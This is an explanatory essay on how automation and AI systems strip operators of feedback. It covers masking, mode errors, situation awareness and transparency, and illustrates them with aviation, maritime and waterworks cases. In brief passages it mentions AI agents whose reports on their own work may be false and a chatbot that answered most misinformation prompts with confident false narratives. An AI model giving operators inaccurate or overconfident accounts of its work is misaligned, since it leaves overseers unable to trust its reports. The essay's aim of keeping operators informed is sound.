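# Keeping operators informed when AI takes over part of the work: lost feedback and the display of modes, status and upcoming actions

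## Feedback, operating modes and situation awareness

Automation seldom removes people from a job altogether. An autopilot holds an airliner's course while the pilots remain responsible for the flight. An automatic controller keeps a reactor at temperature while someone in a control room monitors it. A language-model agent, a program that works through a task in many steps and uses other software, edits a company's records on behalf of an employee who must answer for the result. These people are all *operators*, meaning people responsible for the outcome of a process that an automated or AI system partly controls. Operators do less by hand than their predecessors did, and they often have less information about the process. People learn much of what they know about a process by working on it, so when a machine does the work, they stop getting that knowledge unless somebody designs another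 way to supply it.

Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with technical systems, have known about this problem for over forty years. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) described it in *Ironies of Automation*, mostly in the context of process plants. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, define an irony in her sense as a solution that makes a problem bigger. In the 1990s researchers studied the problem in airline cockpits, where the automation was doing things pilots had not expected. A 1999 review of cockpit automation problems by Funk and colleagues named poor understanding of the automation and poor visibility of what it was doing as two of the biggest factors behind accidents and incidents. Researchers extended this work to AI in the 2020s, in the US National Academies' committee report *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), written largely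 with military operations in mind, and in a paper by the engineer Mica Endsley (2023), *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, whose title is a reference to Bainbridge's.

### The control loop

In *The "Problem" of Automation*, Norman (1989) describes a control loop as having a desired state, a means of adjusting the system towards that state, and a comparison of the actual state with the desired one, so that a mismatch leads to another correction. Someone filling a bath by hand is running such a loop. They want warm water up to a certain height, adjust two taps, and check the height by eye and the warmth by hand.

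*Feedback* is any signal from which the operator can learn what the process or the AI system is doing and with what effect, even if nobody designed it. The sound of running water is an example. Cabe and Pittenger (2000), in *Human sensitivity to acoustic information from vessel filling*, used a cylindrical vessel, whose resonant pitch rises as it fills. People could reliably tell whether the level was rising, falling or steady. In a second experiment, participants controlled the filling well by ear alone, but better when they could use several senses together.

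With an automatic valve, the bather sets a water level and a temperature of 38 °C and leaves the room. The feedback loop still exists and may well work better than before, but a sensor now makes the comparison and a motor makes the correction. The bather no longer sees the water rise, hears the pitch change or feels the heat.

Operators also lose a less obvious kind of feedback, the effort of correcting. Suppose the hot-water tank is running out. A person at the taps would notice having to open the hot tap further and further. The valve makes the same correction and keeps the bath at 38 °C until it can open no further. The water then cools, and there is no hot water left to warm it. Bainbridge described the same problem in process plants, where automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by working against it, so that no trend appears until the variable is beyond control. She wanted automatic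 systems to watch for unusual movement of the variables as well as correct it. She also wrote that these systems "should fail obviously" rather than get worse gradually. Engineers admire people's ability to get worse gradually, but in a machine it hides the failure from whoever is monitoring.

An operator who no longer follows the process closely enough to notice a failure or take over well is *out of the loop*. Norman blamed this on missing feedback rather than on automation itself. Bainbridge thought the monitoring job was partly at fault. Vigilance studies going back to 1950 had shown that even highly motivated people cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens on the source they are watching. Operators therefore have to rely on alarms, but then someone has to notice when the alarms fail. Making operators keep a log does not solve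 this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. If engineers installed a computer because it decides faster and on more variables than a person can, the operator cannot check each decision as the computer makes it. The operator can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable, which Bainbridge called an impossible task if human judgement was inadequate to begin with.

### Takeover

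*Takeover* is the transfer of control from the system to the operator. It may be planned, as when a driver resumes steering before a motorway exit, or forced, as when a sensor fails.

Bainbridge gives two reasons why forced takeovers go badly, one of which is the loss of manual skill. An experienced plant operator moves a process to a new level with few actions and little overshoot, whereas a novice makes it oscillate around the target. Fine timing fades without practice, so a former expert who has spent years monitoring may perform like a novice when taking over. That operator has to wait for feedback after each action and cannot easily tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault in the plant or a misjudged correction. Taking over also requires more skill than average, because something has usually gone wrong by the time a person must step in.

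The other part is knowledge of the current state. Operators who run a process by hand keep in mind predictions and half-made decisions about it. These take time to build, and an operator called in by an alarm has not had that time. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get the feel of the plant.

A display helps most when the operator has at least some time to use it, so its value depends on the speed of the process. If the process can safely run for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening, a manual shutdown is feasible. When there is less time than that, but more than a few seconds, heavily practised manual responses can gain some time. For failures that develop within a few seconds and without warning, Bainbridge held that only a reliable automatic response will do, and that if engineers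 cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the process.

### Modes, status and upcoming actions

Suppose the bath valve now has two modes instead of one. A *mode* is a state in which a system follows a particular set of goals and rules, so the same input can have different effects in different modes. In "fill" mode, the valve runs water up to the chosen height, and the plus button raises that height. In "keep warm" mode, it holds the temperature, and the plus button makes the water hotter.

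A bather who thinks the valve is still filling the bath and presses plus to make it deeper makes it hotter instead. This is a *mode error*, an action or failure to act that would have been right in the mode the operator believed was active but is wrong in the actual one. Nadine Sarter and David Woods made mode errors a central topic of cockpit research in the 1990s. The bather's mistake is easy to understand because the valve switched from "fill" to "keep warm" by itself when the water reached the set height. This is an *uncommanded mode change*, which the system makes without a direct instruction from the operator at that moment, even if somebody chose the settings behind it earlier. The unexpected heat is an *automation surprise*, an event in which the system does something the operator did not expect or fails to do something the operator expected. Surprises can also have causes unrelated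 to modes, such as a jammed valve.

Operators therefore need to know more than the mode. *Status* is the current condition of the system and its inputs, including whether it is running or has failed, whether its data are fresh or stale, and how close it is to its limits. The valve can be in the mode the bather wants while limescale on the sensor makes every reading five degrees too low. An *upcoming action* is what the system will do next if nobody intervenes, including when and under what condition. On the valve's panel, "filling" would give the mode, "last temperature reading four minutes ago" the status, and "stops at 30 cm, in about three minutes" the upcoming action. Any of these can be right while another is missing or wrong.

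### Situation awareness

Whether such signals help depends on how the operator interprets them. The resulting understanding is usually called *situation awareness*. Endsley's 1988 definition, which the National Academies adopt, has three levels: perceiving what is there, comprehending what it means, and projecting what will happen in the near future.

Suppose a plant operator is supervising an automatic controller on a storage tank. She perceives that the tank is 80 per cent full and that the level is rising by two percentage points a minute. She comprehends that the outlet valve has stayed shut although the controller has ordered it open. She projects that the tank will overflow in ten minutes unless someone acts. A panel that showed only the current level, however clearly and accurately, would support perception but leave her to work out the rest by remembering earlier readings.

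An operator who works with AI needs this kind of grasp of the AI system as well as of the tank: how it is performing and will perform, what condition it is in, and what information it has. (Endsley divides the subject further, into awareness of the task, of the AI and of the teamwork between them.)

A fair amount of evidence supports the concept. The National Academies cite a meta-analysis in which Endsley found 47 studies, from a variety of fields, where situation awareness predicted performance. This counts only studies that found the link, so it is better evidence that the link occurs in many kinds of work than that it always holds. However, people are poor judges of their own awareness. A second meta-analysis by Endsley, of 37 studies, found very little correlation between objective measures of situation awareness and people's own ratings. In a 2023 survey of Tesla drivers by Nordhoff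 and colleagues, 46 per cent believed that the car's Autopilot improved their situation awareness, while 45 per cent reported more complacency and 15 per cent reported mind-wandering and fatigued driving. Endsley points out that both could be true at different times, since a driver who does not have to steer can use the freedom to look around or to stop looking. Drivers cannot tell which of the two they are doing, so they do not know when to pay more attention.

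Endsley sums up three decades of research on automation in what she calls the automation conundrum. The more automation a system has, and the more reliable it is, the less likely its operators are to be aware of critical information and able to take over when needed. She traces the resulting accidents to poor displays, to lapses of vigilance and complacency, and to the loss of mental engagement that comes with watching rather than doing. A better display directly addresses the first cause. Endsley acknowledges that even with a good display, people who rely on the AI and have turned their attention elsewhere may miss a problem that needs them, particularly in continuous tasks such as driving or flying.

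### Transparency and explanation

Here, *transparency* means information about the system's state, reliability and intentions, shown in real time. An *explanation* is an account of why the system produced an output, or of how it generally works, and usually comes afterwards. This distinction follows the National Academies, which use the terms display transparency and explainability. Writers on AI also use "transparency" more broadly, for example for openness about an organisation, training data or an algorithm.

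A car is steering itself along a motorway with worn lane markings. A transparent display shows that the camera has lost the left-hand line and that the car will hand back the steering in eight seconds. An explanation, perhaps given in a report after the drive, might be that low sun on the worn paint produced a pattern that was rare in the lane detector's training data. The explanation is more informative about the detector, but the driver needs to know that the line is lost and how much time is left. At 110 km/h the car covers about 30 metres every second, so a driver who spends five of the eight seconds reading about training data travels about 150 metres without learning what to do.

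The explanation is useful later, because it improves the driver's *mental model*, the understanding of how the system behaves that a person brings to the next trip. The committee held roughly this view, that decisions in fast-moving work will rest mainly on real-time transparency, while explanations will mostly build understanding for the future. When there is time to read and think, as when someone reviews an agent's proposed changes before they take effect, both transparency and explanations can directly inform the decision.

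The committee offered this as its opinion, but had some experimental evidence that transparency helps. Wickens and colleagues reviewed 15 studies and found significant evidence that transparency counters the harm of being out of the loop. Studies in this field differ widely in what they display, so the overall benefit is better established than the value of any particular item. Explanations can also leave operators worse off by increasing their trust in a system for no good reason. The committee cites experiments in which explanations raised people's trust without giving them any meaningful new information.

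Miller argued, in a 2021 paper that the committee cites, that people in demanding military settings will be too overloaded to review an AI system's performance as it works, and so must gain their understanding beforehand, in training and briefings, or afterwards, in debriefings. The committee left the matter open for research. This objection to real-time displays is much stronger against a screen that has to be studied than against one line that a driver can read at a glance.

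### What AI adds to older automation

Everything so far applies to a thermostat or a 1980s autopilot. Endsley (2023) argues that AI based on machine learning keeps the old difficulties and adds new ones. The first of her five ironies, that AI is "still not that intelligent", describes the systems of early 2023 and has dated. The rest of her argument depends much less on AI being weak. If the automation conundrum is right, more capable systems make the operator's position worse.

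Engineers wrote the rules of older autopilots, so a manual could in principle list the conditions under which an autopilot would climb, level off or disconnect. Pilots still struggled to learn those rules. A machine-learning system gets its behaviour from patterns in data, so there may be no such list. Even its developers often do not know which features of a situation it relies on. Researchers, including Endsley, have extracted approximate rules from some learned systems, but she finds that such methods have often helped developers more than users. Operators therefore have to learn from experience how the system behaves. They often misunderstand it, and their misunderstandings are hard to correct.

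The system's behaviour also changes. In the slides of her talk *Explainable and Transparent AI*, Endsley (2019) warned that developers may update a learning system daily, weekly or monthly, so training an operator once is not enough. Even a model that stays fixed between releases can handle a familiar case differently after an update, and an operator who knew the old version well may be the least likely to suspect the change. A display of current performance and limits has an advantage over a training course here because it can reflect the version that is running.

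People normally judge how far to rely on information by its source, its age, and whether it conflicts with other information or looks noisy. A conventional instrument panel can keep such cues in view, as when two gauges disagree or a reading flickers. A chatbot blends many sources into uniformly confident prose, so the reliable and unreliable parts read alike. Endsley cites a January 2023 test in which Brewster and colleagues asked ChatGPT 100 questions on known misinformation topics and got false narratives on 80 of them. That model has long since been replaced, and Endsley herself expected the filtering to improve, but she argued that readers of fluent text have no means of telling a good answer from a bad one, however often the answers are good. She therefore wants AI systems to state explicitly the source and reliability of their information and their confidence in their own assessments.

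## Finding the feedback that an AI system removes or changes

Designers seldom intend to take feedback away from operators. According to Norman, it gets lost because an engineer who automates a function has finished the job once the device performs it. The device can work without telling anyone what it is doing, so information for the operator looks like an extra. Operators need that information because equipment fails and unexpected things happen, but neither shows up when the engineer demonstrates normal operation. Somebody therefore has to look for the lost feedback deliberately, preferably before the system goes into use.

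### Norman's argument

In *Problem of Automation* (1990), Norman blamed poor feedback and interaction for many industrial accidents that critics at the time attributed to "overautomation". His evidence was three cases from aviation. When he later put the paper on his website, he added that it was still relevant after 15 years, especially as automation moved into cars.

In 1985 a China Airlines Boeing 747 slowly lost power in its outer right engine. This would have turned the aircraft to the right, but the autopilot compensated until it reached its limit. In Norman's account, the crew then had too little time to find the cause. The aircraft rolled and dived 31,500 feet before they regained control, and it was severely damaged.

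The crew were luckier in a second case, which their captain reported to a voluntary NASA scheme for aviation incidents. At 35,000 feet the second officer, who looked after the fuel, was feeding all three engines from tank 2 when he saw the level in tank 3 dropping. He mentioned it, and the captain sent him into the cabin to look at the wing. Meanwhile the captain noticed that the control wheel was cocked to the right, and told the first officer to disconnect the autopilot. The aircraft then tended to roll. Fuel was pouring from one wing, the aircraft was about 2,000 pounds out of balance, and the autopilot had been compensating for the imbalance.

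Both autopilots moved the pilots' own controls, so in theory either crew could have seen the problem early from the position of the wheel. A pilot flying by hand would have had to hold the wheel over, but a pilot using the autopilot had to notice its angle by eye. Norman later took part in an informal re-run of the fuel leak in a Boeing 727 simulator. The second officer again failed to notice the wheel's angle, although he had read the report of the original incident. One informal run is weak evidence, but it fits what happened in the air, where data in front of the operators did not work as feedback.

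Norman then imagined the captain handing control to a human first officer instead of the autopilot. The captain would not be flying the plane in either case, but the first officer would probably have said something like "I seem to be correcting this thing more and more", and the crew would have started looking for a reason. In the fuel leak, the second officer's remark was enough to start a search for the cause, even though he did not know what was wrong.

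However, people do not always speak up or answer, as Norman's third case shows. In 1979 a commuter aircraft crashed while landing on Cape Cod. The captain was incapacitated, and may already have died of a heart attack, but the first officer had not realised. The captain was also president of the airline, had just hired the first officer and hardly ever answered his callouts, so his silence on the approach seemed normal. In an earlier simulator study by United Airlines, captains pretended to be subtly incapacitated during an approach, and a quarter of the simulated aircraft hit the ground. Other crew members needed between 30 seconds and four minutes to recognise and correct the problem. Norman used the Cape Cod case to show that feedback can be missing even without automation. The case also shows that real crew members do not always communicate as well as the talkative first officer in his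 thought experiment. In a designed system, silence can warn operators only if they are used to getting an answer.

### Less intelligent or more intelligent?

Norman thought that automation had reached an awkward intermediate level of intelligence. It could take over the work, but it could not handle every abnormality or keep people informed as a colleague would. He concluded that it should become either less intelligent or more intelligent.

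His own cases only partly support this. He conceded that any competent computer scientist could write a program to detect an autopilot compensating more and more, or fuel disappearing from a tank not in use. Either program would have handled its case without making the autopilot much more intelligent. But he said the next anomaly would occur in a different system and be of a slightly different kind. Recognising it would require a machine that understood how the aircraft's systems and settings fitted together, and nobody knew how to build one. The argument for more intelligence therefore applies to problems that designers have not foreseen, while a simple monitor may be enough for a disturbance they can foresee.

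Making a system less intelligent gives operators back some of their cues, but it also gives them back the work. Norman credited automation with better productivity, quality and fuel efficiency, and noted that airline accident rates had fallen as automation spread. He also listed drawbacks of the old manual jobs, including heavy mental workload and a reliance on people being continually alert. Removing automation is reasonable where the manual work is light and the cues are valuable, but it gives up many benefits if the aim is only to recover one missing signal.

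The other option is more realistic now than it was in 1989, because a language model can produce the kind of remark that Norman wanted from an autopilot. But the remark may come at the wrong moment or be false, and an agent's reports on its own work need to be checked. *Ironies of artificial intelligence* also gives a reason to doubt that intelligence alone would help, since people find a system harder to understand as it becomes more intelligent and adaptive. A more intelligent autopilot might cope with the failing engine for longer and still leave the crew uninformed. Norman's diagnosis has therefore held up better than his remedy of more intelligence, which helps operators if designers use some of it to keep them informed.

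The feedback also has to avoid annoying the operator. Norman complained that the systems of his day either presented too little or nagged like a "back-seat driver". He particularly criticized alarms in which each instrument sounds a buzzer when its reading crosses a single threshold. Such alarms multiply, are unreliable, and don't show a trend until it reaches the threshold.

### Five kinds of loss

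Norman's two autopilot cases are examples of masking, in which a system hides a disturbance by compensating for it. Systems can also remove or change feedback in other ways, and one AI system may do so in several ways at once.

The most obvious losses are physical cues, such as sounds, smells, vibrations and the feel of a control. Norman cites Shoshana Zuboff's description of a modern paper mill, where operators had once walked the floor, smelling, hearing and feeling the process. They now sat above it in an air-conditioned, soundproof glass room, with meters and displays that did not give them the same information. Designers easily overlook physical cues because they were never part of the equipment's specification. The smell of an overheating bearing, for example, does not appear on the list of functions that the new system has to reproduce.

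An AI system can remove feedback by replacing raw data with a summary. Suppose a call-centre supervisor used to watch the queue, and an AI system now routes the calls and reports an average wait of four minutes. If nine callers waited two minutes and the tenth waited 22, the average is correct, but the supervisor can't tell from it that somebody waited 22 minutes. A summary can also discourage people from checking it. Endsley, in *Flight Crews & Modern Aircraft*, a talk to the Royal Aeronautical Society, described navigation displays that drew the programmed route as a clear line across the map but showed no terrain heights. Pilots could compare the route with a paper chart, but the computer and the charts sometimes used different names for the same points, which made the comparison slow and prone to error. Under time pressure, crews were likely to ignore the chart and rely on the more conspicuous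 display, even if somebody had programmed the wrong route into it.

Late feedback is harmful even when it is complete. A clerk who submits invoices by hand learns from the first rejection that a customer has changed its reference format, and gets the second invoice right. If an agent submits 400 invoices to that customer overnight, the clerk sees all 400 rejections the next morning, too late to prevent the repeated error.

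Lastly, an AI system can remove cues to how reliable an answer is. An engineer asks a junior colleague whether a pump can run at 90 °C. The colleague hesitates and says that it probably can, but that he has only found the manual for the previous model. A language model working from the same manual may answer, "Yes, the pump can run at 90 °C." The engineer then loses the hesitation and the detail about the manual, either of which would have been a reason to check. *Ironies of artificial intelligence* points out that people tend to anchor on a system's recommendation and then look for information that agrees or disagrees with it. The unqualified "yes" will therefore also affect how the engineer searches.

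Systems that do not write prose can also leave out these cues. *Introduction to Human-Computer Interaction* (2025) describes a study in which Cai and colleagues interviewed 21 pathologists who used a neural network to help diagnose prostate cancer. The pathologists needed to learn more about its strengths and limitations to use it effectively, and they wanted to know what its designers had meant it to do and what kind of data they had trained it on. Pathologists who ask a colleague for a second opinion often already know the equivalent facts about that colleague.

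### A leak that the level does not show

When a controller masks a fault, the reading that operators watch most closely can be accurate throughout and still mislead them. For example, a controller keeps the water in a tank at a constant level by adjusting an inlet valve, which can add up to 20 litres a minute above the normal inflow. A leak starts at zero and grows by 1 litre a minute every minute, so after *t* minutes the tank is leaking *t* litres a minute.

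For the first 20 minutes the controller replaces all the lost water, so the level stays constant even though 200 litres leak out. After that the valve cannot open any further, and at minute *t* the tank is losing *t* − 20 litres a minute. By then it is missing a total of (*t* − 20)²/2 litres. If the inflow had stayed at its normal rate, *t*²/2 litres would be missing, as shown in the last column of the table.

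| Minute | Leak (litres a minute) | Extra inflow (litres a minute) | Share of reserve in use | Missing from the tank (litres) | Missing without the controller (litres) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 25% | 0 | 12.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 50% | 0 | 50 |
| 20 | 20 | 20 | 100% | 0 | 200 |
| 25 | 25 | 20 | 100% | 12.5 | 312.5 |
| 30 | 30 | 20 | 100% | 50 | 450 |

Suppose a low-level alarm sounds when 50 litres are missing. Without the controller, it sounds at minute 10, when the leak is 10 litres a minute and the operator can stop the fall by using half of the inlet valve's reserve. With the controller, it sounds at minute 30, when the leak is three times as large and the valve is already fully open. By then the controller has kept 400 litres in the tank that would otherwise be missing, which may be worthwhile. But the operator's easiest response was to open the valve further, and the controller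 had already opened it fully before the operator knew about the leak.

A display of the valve's effort (the extra inflow as a share of the reserve) shows the trend from the start. At minute 5 it reads 25 per cent and is rising by 5 percentage points a minute, so an operator can work out that the reserve will run out in 15 minutes. An alert at 50 per cent would sound at minute 10, 20 minutes before the low-level alarm.

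In a real plant, if normal demand varies by 5 litres a minute, the first few minutes of the leak will look like ordinary variation. A steady rise in effort may also mean that customers are using more water, so the operator needs an outflow reading, or some other check, to tell higher demand from a leak. In the fuel-leak case, the control wheel already gave some indication of the autopilot's effort, but nobody noticed it until the second officer had raised the alarm. Norman suggested that the autopilot might have signalled when it was compensating more than usual, or more than when the crew first engaged it. For the tank, the designer could show the normal range of effort beside the current level and draw attention to a sustained departure from that range. Neither design requires the automation to identify the leak.

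### What restored feedback cannot repair

Restoring a lost signal will not necessarily bring an operator back into the loop. In *The out-of-the-loop performance problem and level of control in automation* (1995), Endsley and Kiris automated a navigation task with an expert system, a type of AI program that typically works from rules written by people. They measured how quickly participants made decisions after the system failed. Low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions. How much control participants had while working with the system was a major factor in how much awareness they lost.

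Their results pointed to passive processing of information as the most likely cause, ahead of lapses of vigilance and changes in feedback. People who have to choose a route must work out how the roads, distances and delays bear on the choice. When they are given a recommended route, they can look at the same facts without doing that work, and they are slower to decide when the recommendations stop.

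This finding limits what a designer can expect from a better display, because a passive operator may see a restored signal without thinking about what it means. The experiment measured how well people recovered when an adviser failed, not whether they noticed a disturbance that a controller was masking, so it does not show that feedback is unimportant. Even an active operator could not have detected the leak from the tank's level before minute 20. The operator needs to see the valve's effort on the display and have a reason to think about it.

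One way to provide that reason is to leave part of the task with the operator. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Endsley and David Kaber had 30 people control a changing process at various levels of automation, with several failures. In the talk on modern aircraft, Endsley summarised results from research of this kind on ten levels, from manual control to full automation. In normal conditions, people did better when the machine carried out the actions and worse when it helped them to generate strategies. After a failure, they recovered most slowly if the system had let them queue tasks well in advance. Queuing both delays feedback and leaves the operator with little to do in the meantime, so this result alone cannot show which matters more. It is still a reason for caution about agents that work through a long list of jobs unattended.

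Endsley's automation conundrum applies here too, because "more automation" includes more functions, longer periods of use, higher levels of automation and longer sequences of tasks. A company that lets an agent handle a month's invoices instead of a day's has added automation, even if the software hasn't changed. *Ironies of artificial intelligence* pairs the conundrum with what Chris Wickens called the lumberjack effect, in which automation improves performance in routine situations but can make the outcome more catastrophic in unusual ones. Both are generalisations from past research. A designer can use them to anticipate whether operators' awareness will rise or fall, but not to work out how much a particular operator will lose.

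### Making a feedback inventory

Designers can find most of the lost feedback by comparing the work before and after the AI system is introduced. They have to start while people still do the job by hand, because later the cues may be gone and the people who used them may have left for other jobs.

The first step is to observe the work. Asking operators what they rely on is useful but not enough, because people are poor judges of their own awareness and may not mention a sound they have heard every day for ten years. The observer can note each time an operator pauses, looks up, walks over to something or asks a colleague a question, and ask soon afterwards what prompted it. An observer who sees only a quiet week will miss the cues that matter in an emergency, and so should also attend start-ups, shift changes and maintenance, and go through past incidents with the people who noticed them first.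 The notes should also cover conversation, since remarks like the second officer's about the fuel would not appear on a diagram of the aircraft's instruments.

The next step is to write down each cue and what the operator uses it for. Each entry should be specific enough for the designer to know what any replacement has to detect, such as "a rough sound from the pump, which means that a bearing is wearing out" rather than "pump noise". The entry should also note whether the AI system will remove, mask, summarise or delay the cue, or strip out signs of doubt. The inventory should include cues that will remain but become easier to miss, as the control wheel did once nobody had to hold it.

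The last step is to decide whether to keep the cue, replace it or deliberately drop it. Keeping every signal would recreate the clutter that Norman complained about, so dropping some is sensible. The record should include why a dropped cue was unnecessary and who agreed to drop it.

The table below applies this to an imaginary waterworks. Operators currently run the pumps and add treatment chemicals by hand. An AI system will soon do both, while the operators supervise from a control room in another building.

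| Cue in the manual job | What operators use it for | What the AI system does to it | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rough sound from a pump | Catching a worn bearing before it fails | Removes it, because nobody is near the pump | Replace with a vibration sensor and a trend line |
| Having to open the inlet valve further and further | Suspecting a leak or a blockage | Masks it by making the correction automatically | Replace with a display of valve effort beside its normal range |
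| Separate levels for six tanks | Spotting one tank that fills too slowly | Summarises them as "storage 82% full" | Keep the six levels next to the total |
| Change in water quality after each chemical dose | Learning how strongly the water is reacting | Delays it by reporting once an hour | Keep by showing each dose and its result as they occur |
| Colleague's comment that a gauge "has been sticking" | Checking the gauge before relying on it | Strips out the doubt in a fluent handover note | Replace by giving the source and age of each figure and marking doubtful ones |
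| Warmth of a motor casing | Judging how hard the motor is working | Removes it | Drop, because the display already shows motor current |

The replacements have to be tested to find out whether they work. A vibration sensor may miss a fault that an experienced operator would have heard, so it makes sense to run the sensor alongside the operators for a while and compare what each detects. The same trial can test how useful the original cues were. Cabe and Pittenger measured how well people could fill a vessel by ear, and a waterworks could similarly play its operators recordings of good and worn pumps. If the operators cannot tell the pumps apart, the sound was less useful than people believed.

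An inventory made this way lists only the signals that people needed when there was no AI system to supervise. It leaves out the system's own status and whether the system's actions will meet the operator's goals. Endsley (2018), in *A Model of Human Autonomy Interaction*, includes the second among the questions that an operator has to ask. At the waterworks, no one has needed a cue that the AI system is reading a stale water-quality measurement, so the designer has to add a row for that cue and leave the first column blank.

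The waterworks should also review the table again whenever it gives the system more to do or changes the display. The decision about the motor casing, for example, depends on operators being able to see the motor current. If a later redesign merges that reading into a general "pump health" score, operators will have lost both the warmth of the casing and the reading that replaced it.

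## Accidents in which operators lacked feedback

A feedback inventory is a prediction about what operators will miss. Accident investigators work backwards from wreckage, recordings and interviews to reconstruct what a system was doing, what its operators believed and what the displays showed. In each of the five cases below, one more piece of information would have exposed the gap between the operators' beliefs and the facts. It is harder to know whether that information would also have prevented the accident.

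### The Royal Majesty, 1995

The cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people on board. The following night it ran aground near Nantucket Island, about 17 nautical miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), traced the navigation error to the GPS antenna cable, which had come loose about 52 minutes after departure.

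Without satellite signals, the GPS receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its last known position, its heading and its speed. The estimate did not allow for wind and current. The autopilot steered by the receiver's positions, so the estimated position stayed on the planned route while the wind and sea carried the ship to the west.

To guard against bad positions, the autopilot made its own dead-reckoning estimate and would sound a loud alarm if this differed from the receiver's position by more than 200 metres. But once the receiver had lost the satellites, it also used dead reckoning, based on the same compass and speed data. The two positions therefore agreed for the rest of the voyage, so the alarm did not sound.

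The ship drifted 17 miles off its route in about 33 hours. At that average rate of half a knot, it would have been 200 metres off in roughly 13 minutes. The ship also carried a Loran-C receiver, which used radio stations on land and showed the correct position at the site of the grounding. Near Bermuda the two receivers could differ by a mile even when both were working, so an alarm comparing them would have needed a wider limit. Even with a limit of two miles, the average drift would have set it off in about four hours. The NTSB concluded that such an alarm might have prevented the accident.

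A map on the central console showed the ship on its intended track. The console had switched from satellite positions to estimated ones without any visible sign. The GPS receiver, in the chart room behind the console, had chirped for one second and then displayed "DR" and "SOL" in small letters, meaning that it was using dead reckoning and had no satellite solution. The officers knew what the letters meant and read coordinates from the same small screen every hour to plot on a paper chart, but all of them testified that they had not seen the letters. The paper chart matched the electronic map because both used the same wrong coordinates.

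The receiver had also marked its data as invalid in the signal it sent to the autopilot. Raytheon, the receiver's manufacturer, assumed that other equipment would check the mark. STN Atlas, which made the autopilot, expected a receiver with no satellite signal to send blank or unchanging positions, and had not programmed the autopilot to look for the mark. The installer could have connected the receiver to a loud external alarm but did not.

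The officers did not know that the satellite position had been lost, or for how long. The duration matters because they had seen many short losses, which they called "chopping". These generally lasted a few minutes, made the radar map jump and usually set off the autopilot's alarm. The NTSB thought the officers had come to rely on that alarm instead of checking the receiver. A line on the console reading "No satellite position for 33 hours" would have been hard to confuse with chopping.

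### Strasbourg, 1992

On 20 January 1992, an Airbus A320 of the French airline Air Inter hit a mountain ridge while approaching Strasbourg in the dark. Of the 96 people on board, 87 died. In its final report of 1993, the French commission of inquiry found that the aircraft had been descending at about 3,300 feet a minute. The approach called for a 3.3-degree descent, which at 150 knots is only about 880 feet a minute.

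Pilots used the same knob to set either an angle or a rate of descent, and a push-button determined which. The window above the knob showed "-3.3" for an angle of 3.3 degrees and "-33" for a rate of 3,300 feet a minute, because it left off the last two zeros. A pilot who thought he was setting the angle could therefore have dialled in nearly the right digits and started a descent almost four times too steep.

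The commission did not treat this as established, though accounts of the crash often do. It thought the crew had quite likely either confused the two modes or selected the wrong value. It considered a fault in the control panel highly unlikely but could not exclude one.

The crew appear to have believed that they were on a normal descent, and were concentrating on lining up with the runway. The panel showed which mode was active, and the vertical speed indicator showed the rapid descent. But the window where the pilot made the setting did not show the rate in full, as "-3300", which would have exposed the mistake. Airbus later changed the window to show all four digits. A ground proximity warning would also have given the crew a reason to pull up before they had worked out which mode they were in, but Air Inter had not fitted the aircraft with a warning system.

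### Asiana flight 214, 2013

On 6 July 2013 an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 approached San Francisco too low and too slowly, and hit the sea wall in front of the runway. Three of the 307 people on board died. The weather was good, but the radio signal that normally gives pilots vertical guidance to that runway was out of service, so the crew were making a visual approach.

The NTSB's report, *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall* (2014), describes how the aircraft lost its automatic speed control. The aircraft was too high, and the pilot flying selected a mode called "flight level change", apparently to descend faster. The aircraft began to climb instead, because the altitude set on the panel, 3,000 feet, was above it. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. In that mode, pulling back the levers put the automatic throttle into "HOLD",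 in which it does not move the levers or control speed.

The pilot believed that the throttle would add power if the aircraft became too slow, as it would have in most other modes. It did not, and the speed fell from the target of 137 knots to little more than 100. The crew recognised the problem at about 200 feet but did not begin to abort the landing until the aircraft was below 100 feet and could no longer climb away.

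The pilots' displays accurately showed that the throttle was in "HOLD" mode and that the speed was dropping. But "hold" could easily suggest that the throttle was holding the speed. The label "speed not controlled" would have directly contradicted the pilot's belief that it was. A test pilot from the US aviation regulator had also been surprised by how the throttle behaved in this mode, and had raised concerns about it during certification flights of another Boeing, the 787.

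### The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, 2018 and 2019

Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the sea near Jakarta on 29 October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. The crashes killed 346 people. In both aircraft, a new function called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal part of the tail. MCAS was meant to act when the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, but it relied on one of the aircraft's two sensors for that angle, and in each crash that sensor's readings were wrong.

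The Lion Air crew did not know that MCAS existed, because Boeing had left it out of the pilots' manual. Indonesia's transport safety committee found in its 2019 final report that the faulty sensor was reading about 21 degrees too high. Besides triggering MCAS, this error made the captain's control column shake from take-off to warn of a stall, and made the two pilots' instruments show different speeds and altitudes. The captain repeatedly trimmed the nose back up with a switch on the control column. After each correction, MCAS waited five seconds and could then act again.

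The pilots could see one cue, a large wheel on each side of the central console that turned whenever the tail surface moved. But the wheels also turned in ordinary flight, when another automatic function was adjusting the tail, so their movement did not identify a fault. Boeing had designed a warning for disagreement between the two angle sensors, but because of a software error it worked only on aircraft with an optional extra display, which the Lion Air aircraft did not have.

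The crew needed to know that an automatic function was moving the tail in response to a sensor whose reading differed from that of its twin. The pilots on the aircraft's previous flight had survived the same fault without knowing this. They used two cut-out switches to stop the electric motor that moved the tail, and flew on to Jakarta, but did not record the stall warning or their use of the switches in the maintenance log. A note that the nose had trimmed itself down, and that the switches had stopped it, might have been more useful to the next crew than a description of MCAS.

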